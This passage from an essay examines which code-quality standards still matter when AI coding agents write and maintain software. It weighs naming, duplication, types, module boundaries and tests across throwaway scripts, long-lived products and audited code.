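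Upkeep doesn't compound in any of these cases, because each unit needs the same amount however large the program gets. Zechner claims that upkeep per unit rises as the mess grows. If it starts at 0.004 and rises by 1 percent of that amount for every unit already built, the ceiling drops from 250 units to about 116. At 10 units, though, upkeep per unit is only 10 percent higher than at the start. This effect could easily go unnoticed in an experiment that follows a program through two or three changes, even if it later brought the project to a halt.

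People also do part of the upkeep. If 0.005 of the original 0.02 is time they spend deciding what the program should do and checking that it does it, then the ceiling is 1/0.005, or 200 units, even with free and perfect agents.

Shore says everything he has read suggests agents raise maintenance costs, and he has seen no sign that they reduce them by much. Justin Duke, who runs the newsletter company Buttondown, replies in applied cartography's *Just aim the cannon correctly* that the effect depends on what people use agents for. He gives everyday tasks a difficulty score. Opening a pull request, for example, scores one point for every ten seconds of waiting for tests, five for each extra tool, one per click and ten for each manual check. Two minutes of tests, two extra tools, five clicks and one manual check add up to 37 points. If an agent cuts the tests to 30 seconds and automates the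 manual check, the score falls to 18.

Duke has spent most of his own AI-assisted time in 2026 on improvements like these, and says they were very worthwhile. He thinks the harm comes when teams use agents only to add things, and admits it is harder to get an agent to leave out a feature than to add one. Willison, in *AI should help us produce better code*, agrees that "Shipping worse code with agents is a choice." Neither measures upkeep over several years. Their experience shows that a careful team can use agents for maintenance, but it doesn't show that most teams will.

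### The standards one by one

"Code quality" covers many different rules, and some of them have a much better claim on agents than others.

**Naming** seems to help agents as well as people. Take this function:

```python
def active_users(users):
    return [u for u in users if u.expired]
```

If a function returns expired users but its name suggests otherwise, a reader who trusts the name will use it wrongly. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make this mistake. They renamed variables and functions without changing what the programs did, using either numbered placeholders or names from an unrelated function. The models generally did worse with uninformative or misleading names, and their summaries often described what the false names suggested. Neither better prompts nor extra training solved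 the problem.

The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and current ones may read the code itself more carefully. But an agent often sees only a function's name, in search results or in a line that calls it, and a false name can then mislead even a very capable reader. The choice between `free_slots` and `freeSlots` is a convention and matters to an agent only if the project mixes the two.

The case for **short functions** is weaker. A fixed limit, such as 50 lines, is a guess about how much a person can keep in mind. The commons-bcel and genie tasks suggested that splitting a function helps an agent only if it can go straight to the piece it needs. Some advice about the code inside a function may apply better to agents. Programmers often misread compressed code such as `ready && launch()`, which runs `launch` only if `ready` is true. Borg and colleagues cite research that compared people's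 brain activity with how improbable the same code was to language models, and found that people and models had trouble with similar patterns.

Seemann thinks agents might not need to avoid **duplication** if they can reliably find every copy. Suppose a rule has five copies and an agent finds each one 99 percent of the time. It gets all five about 95 percent of the time, so if a company changes 100 such rules in a year, about five of the changes will be incomplete. One programmer on Hacker News starts a new session after every large refactoring and asks the agent whether any references to the old approach remain. It finds some basically every time. A second search takes little effort and may lower the failure rate, but keeping the rule in one place removes the need to search for copies.

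The rule has exceptions for agents, as it does for people. Lopopolo says his team at OpenAI sometimes had agents rewrite a small part of a public library instead of depending on the whole library, because agents could then read, test and change all of the code they use. People avoid this mainly because it is a lot of work. Inside the team's own program, the rule is that agents should use shared code instead of writing their own helpers.

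The value of **types** doesn't depend much on who reads the code, because a compiler that catches a mistake helps a person and an agent equally. Agents may gain more, because they can act on a compiler error within seconds and writing out the definitions is no burden to them.

**Module boundaries** limit how much code a change affects, and so how much anyone has to read. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* gives this as the main reason to keep programs maintainable even if a model could regenerate them. Ruscio expects people to stop reading most code, and he wants teams to limit how far a fault can spread before someone detects or contains it. Boundaries are one way to do that. Lopopolo writes that companies usually put off an architecture as strict as his team's until they have hundreds of engineers, but that his team, working with agents, needed it early.

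A boundary can also show people whom to talk to. Armin Ronacher, a programmer whom Willison quotes, writes that before agents, anyone who wanted to change a colleague's storage code usually had to read it and ask questions. Much of that time was wasted, but some of it let the two find out whether they still agreed about how the system worked. An agent can make the change without that conversation. The boundary then still protects the code, but it no longer helps the colleagues maintain a shared understanding of the system.

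**Tests** become more important as people read less, and also easier to get wrong. A commenter on Hacker News had seen Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 write tests like this one:

```python
order.total = 190
assert order.total == 190
```

The test puts 190 into the order and then checks that the order contains 190. It would pass even if the program charged every customer the wrong amount. A useful test would create an order, let the program calculate the total, and compare that total with a figure from someone who knows the shop's rules. This is a reason to keep some tests where the coding agent can't change them, as McCarthy's team does with its scenarios.

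### A script, a product and an audit

How much this matters depends on what happens to the code later. The table applies the standards to three kinds of program. It is a judgement based on the evidence so far, and there may be good reasons to judge a particular project differently.

| Standard | Throwaway script | Long-lived product | Code that people must audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | Hardly matters | True names, and one name for each thing | The terms that the auditors use |
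| Short functions | Don't matter | Pieces that a reader can find and use separately | One rule in each piece, so that a person can check it |
| Duplication | Harmless | One copy of any rule that may change | One copy, so that the auditors check it once |
| Types | Useful if they catch a mistake early | Wherever data passes between parts | Also for values people must not confuse, such as dollars and yen |
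| Module boundaries | Unnecessary | Strict, with automatic checks | Strict enough to audit one part at a time |
| Tests | A look at the result may do | Tests of behaviour that the coding agent can't change | The same, in a form that the auditors can follow |

For the script, McCarthy's view is the sensible one, and even Zechner agrees. If someone needs to rename 300 photos once, only the resulting names matter. *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects*, whose author works on systems that last for decades, likewise says that code quality matters only in the long run. But people often don't know in advance which scripts they will keep. A script starts to become a product when someone runs it again the next month and asks for a new feature.

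A long-lived product needs the standards that limit the effort and risk of a change, whether a person or an agent makes it. It can do without many of the others, as Lopopolo's team does without human style preferences. Seemann adds that even a program without human readers would need a record of what each part is guaranteed to do, because no programming language can express all such guarantees in the code itself.

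Audited code is different because a person has to read it, however good agents become. An auditor who must confirm that a bank applies a lending rule correctly has to find the rule in the code and understand how the code applies it. Standards that exist only because human memory and attention are limited therefore still apply in full. They would matter less only if auditors and regulators accepted some other kind of proof, such as test results.

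This problem is already practical at StrongDM, where agents write security software under a rule that no person may review the code. If a fault let an intruder in, the investigators might be the first people to read that code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that the rule inverts the usual way of assigning responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it.

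People and agents can also share the work. After AI models helped find security flaws in Datasette, a tool for publishing databases, Willison and his colleague Alex Garcia spent almost a week on the repairs. For most of them, one produced tests that exposed the flaw and the other produced the fix, so two people looked at the problem as well as the agents. Most code will never get that much human attention, but a team can choose which parts should.
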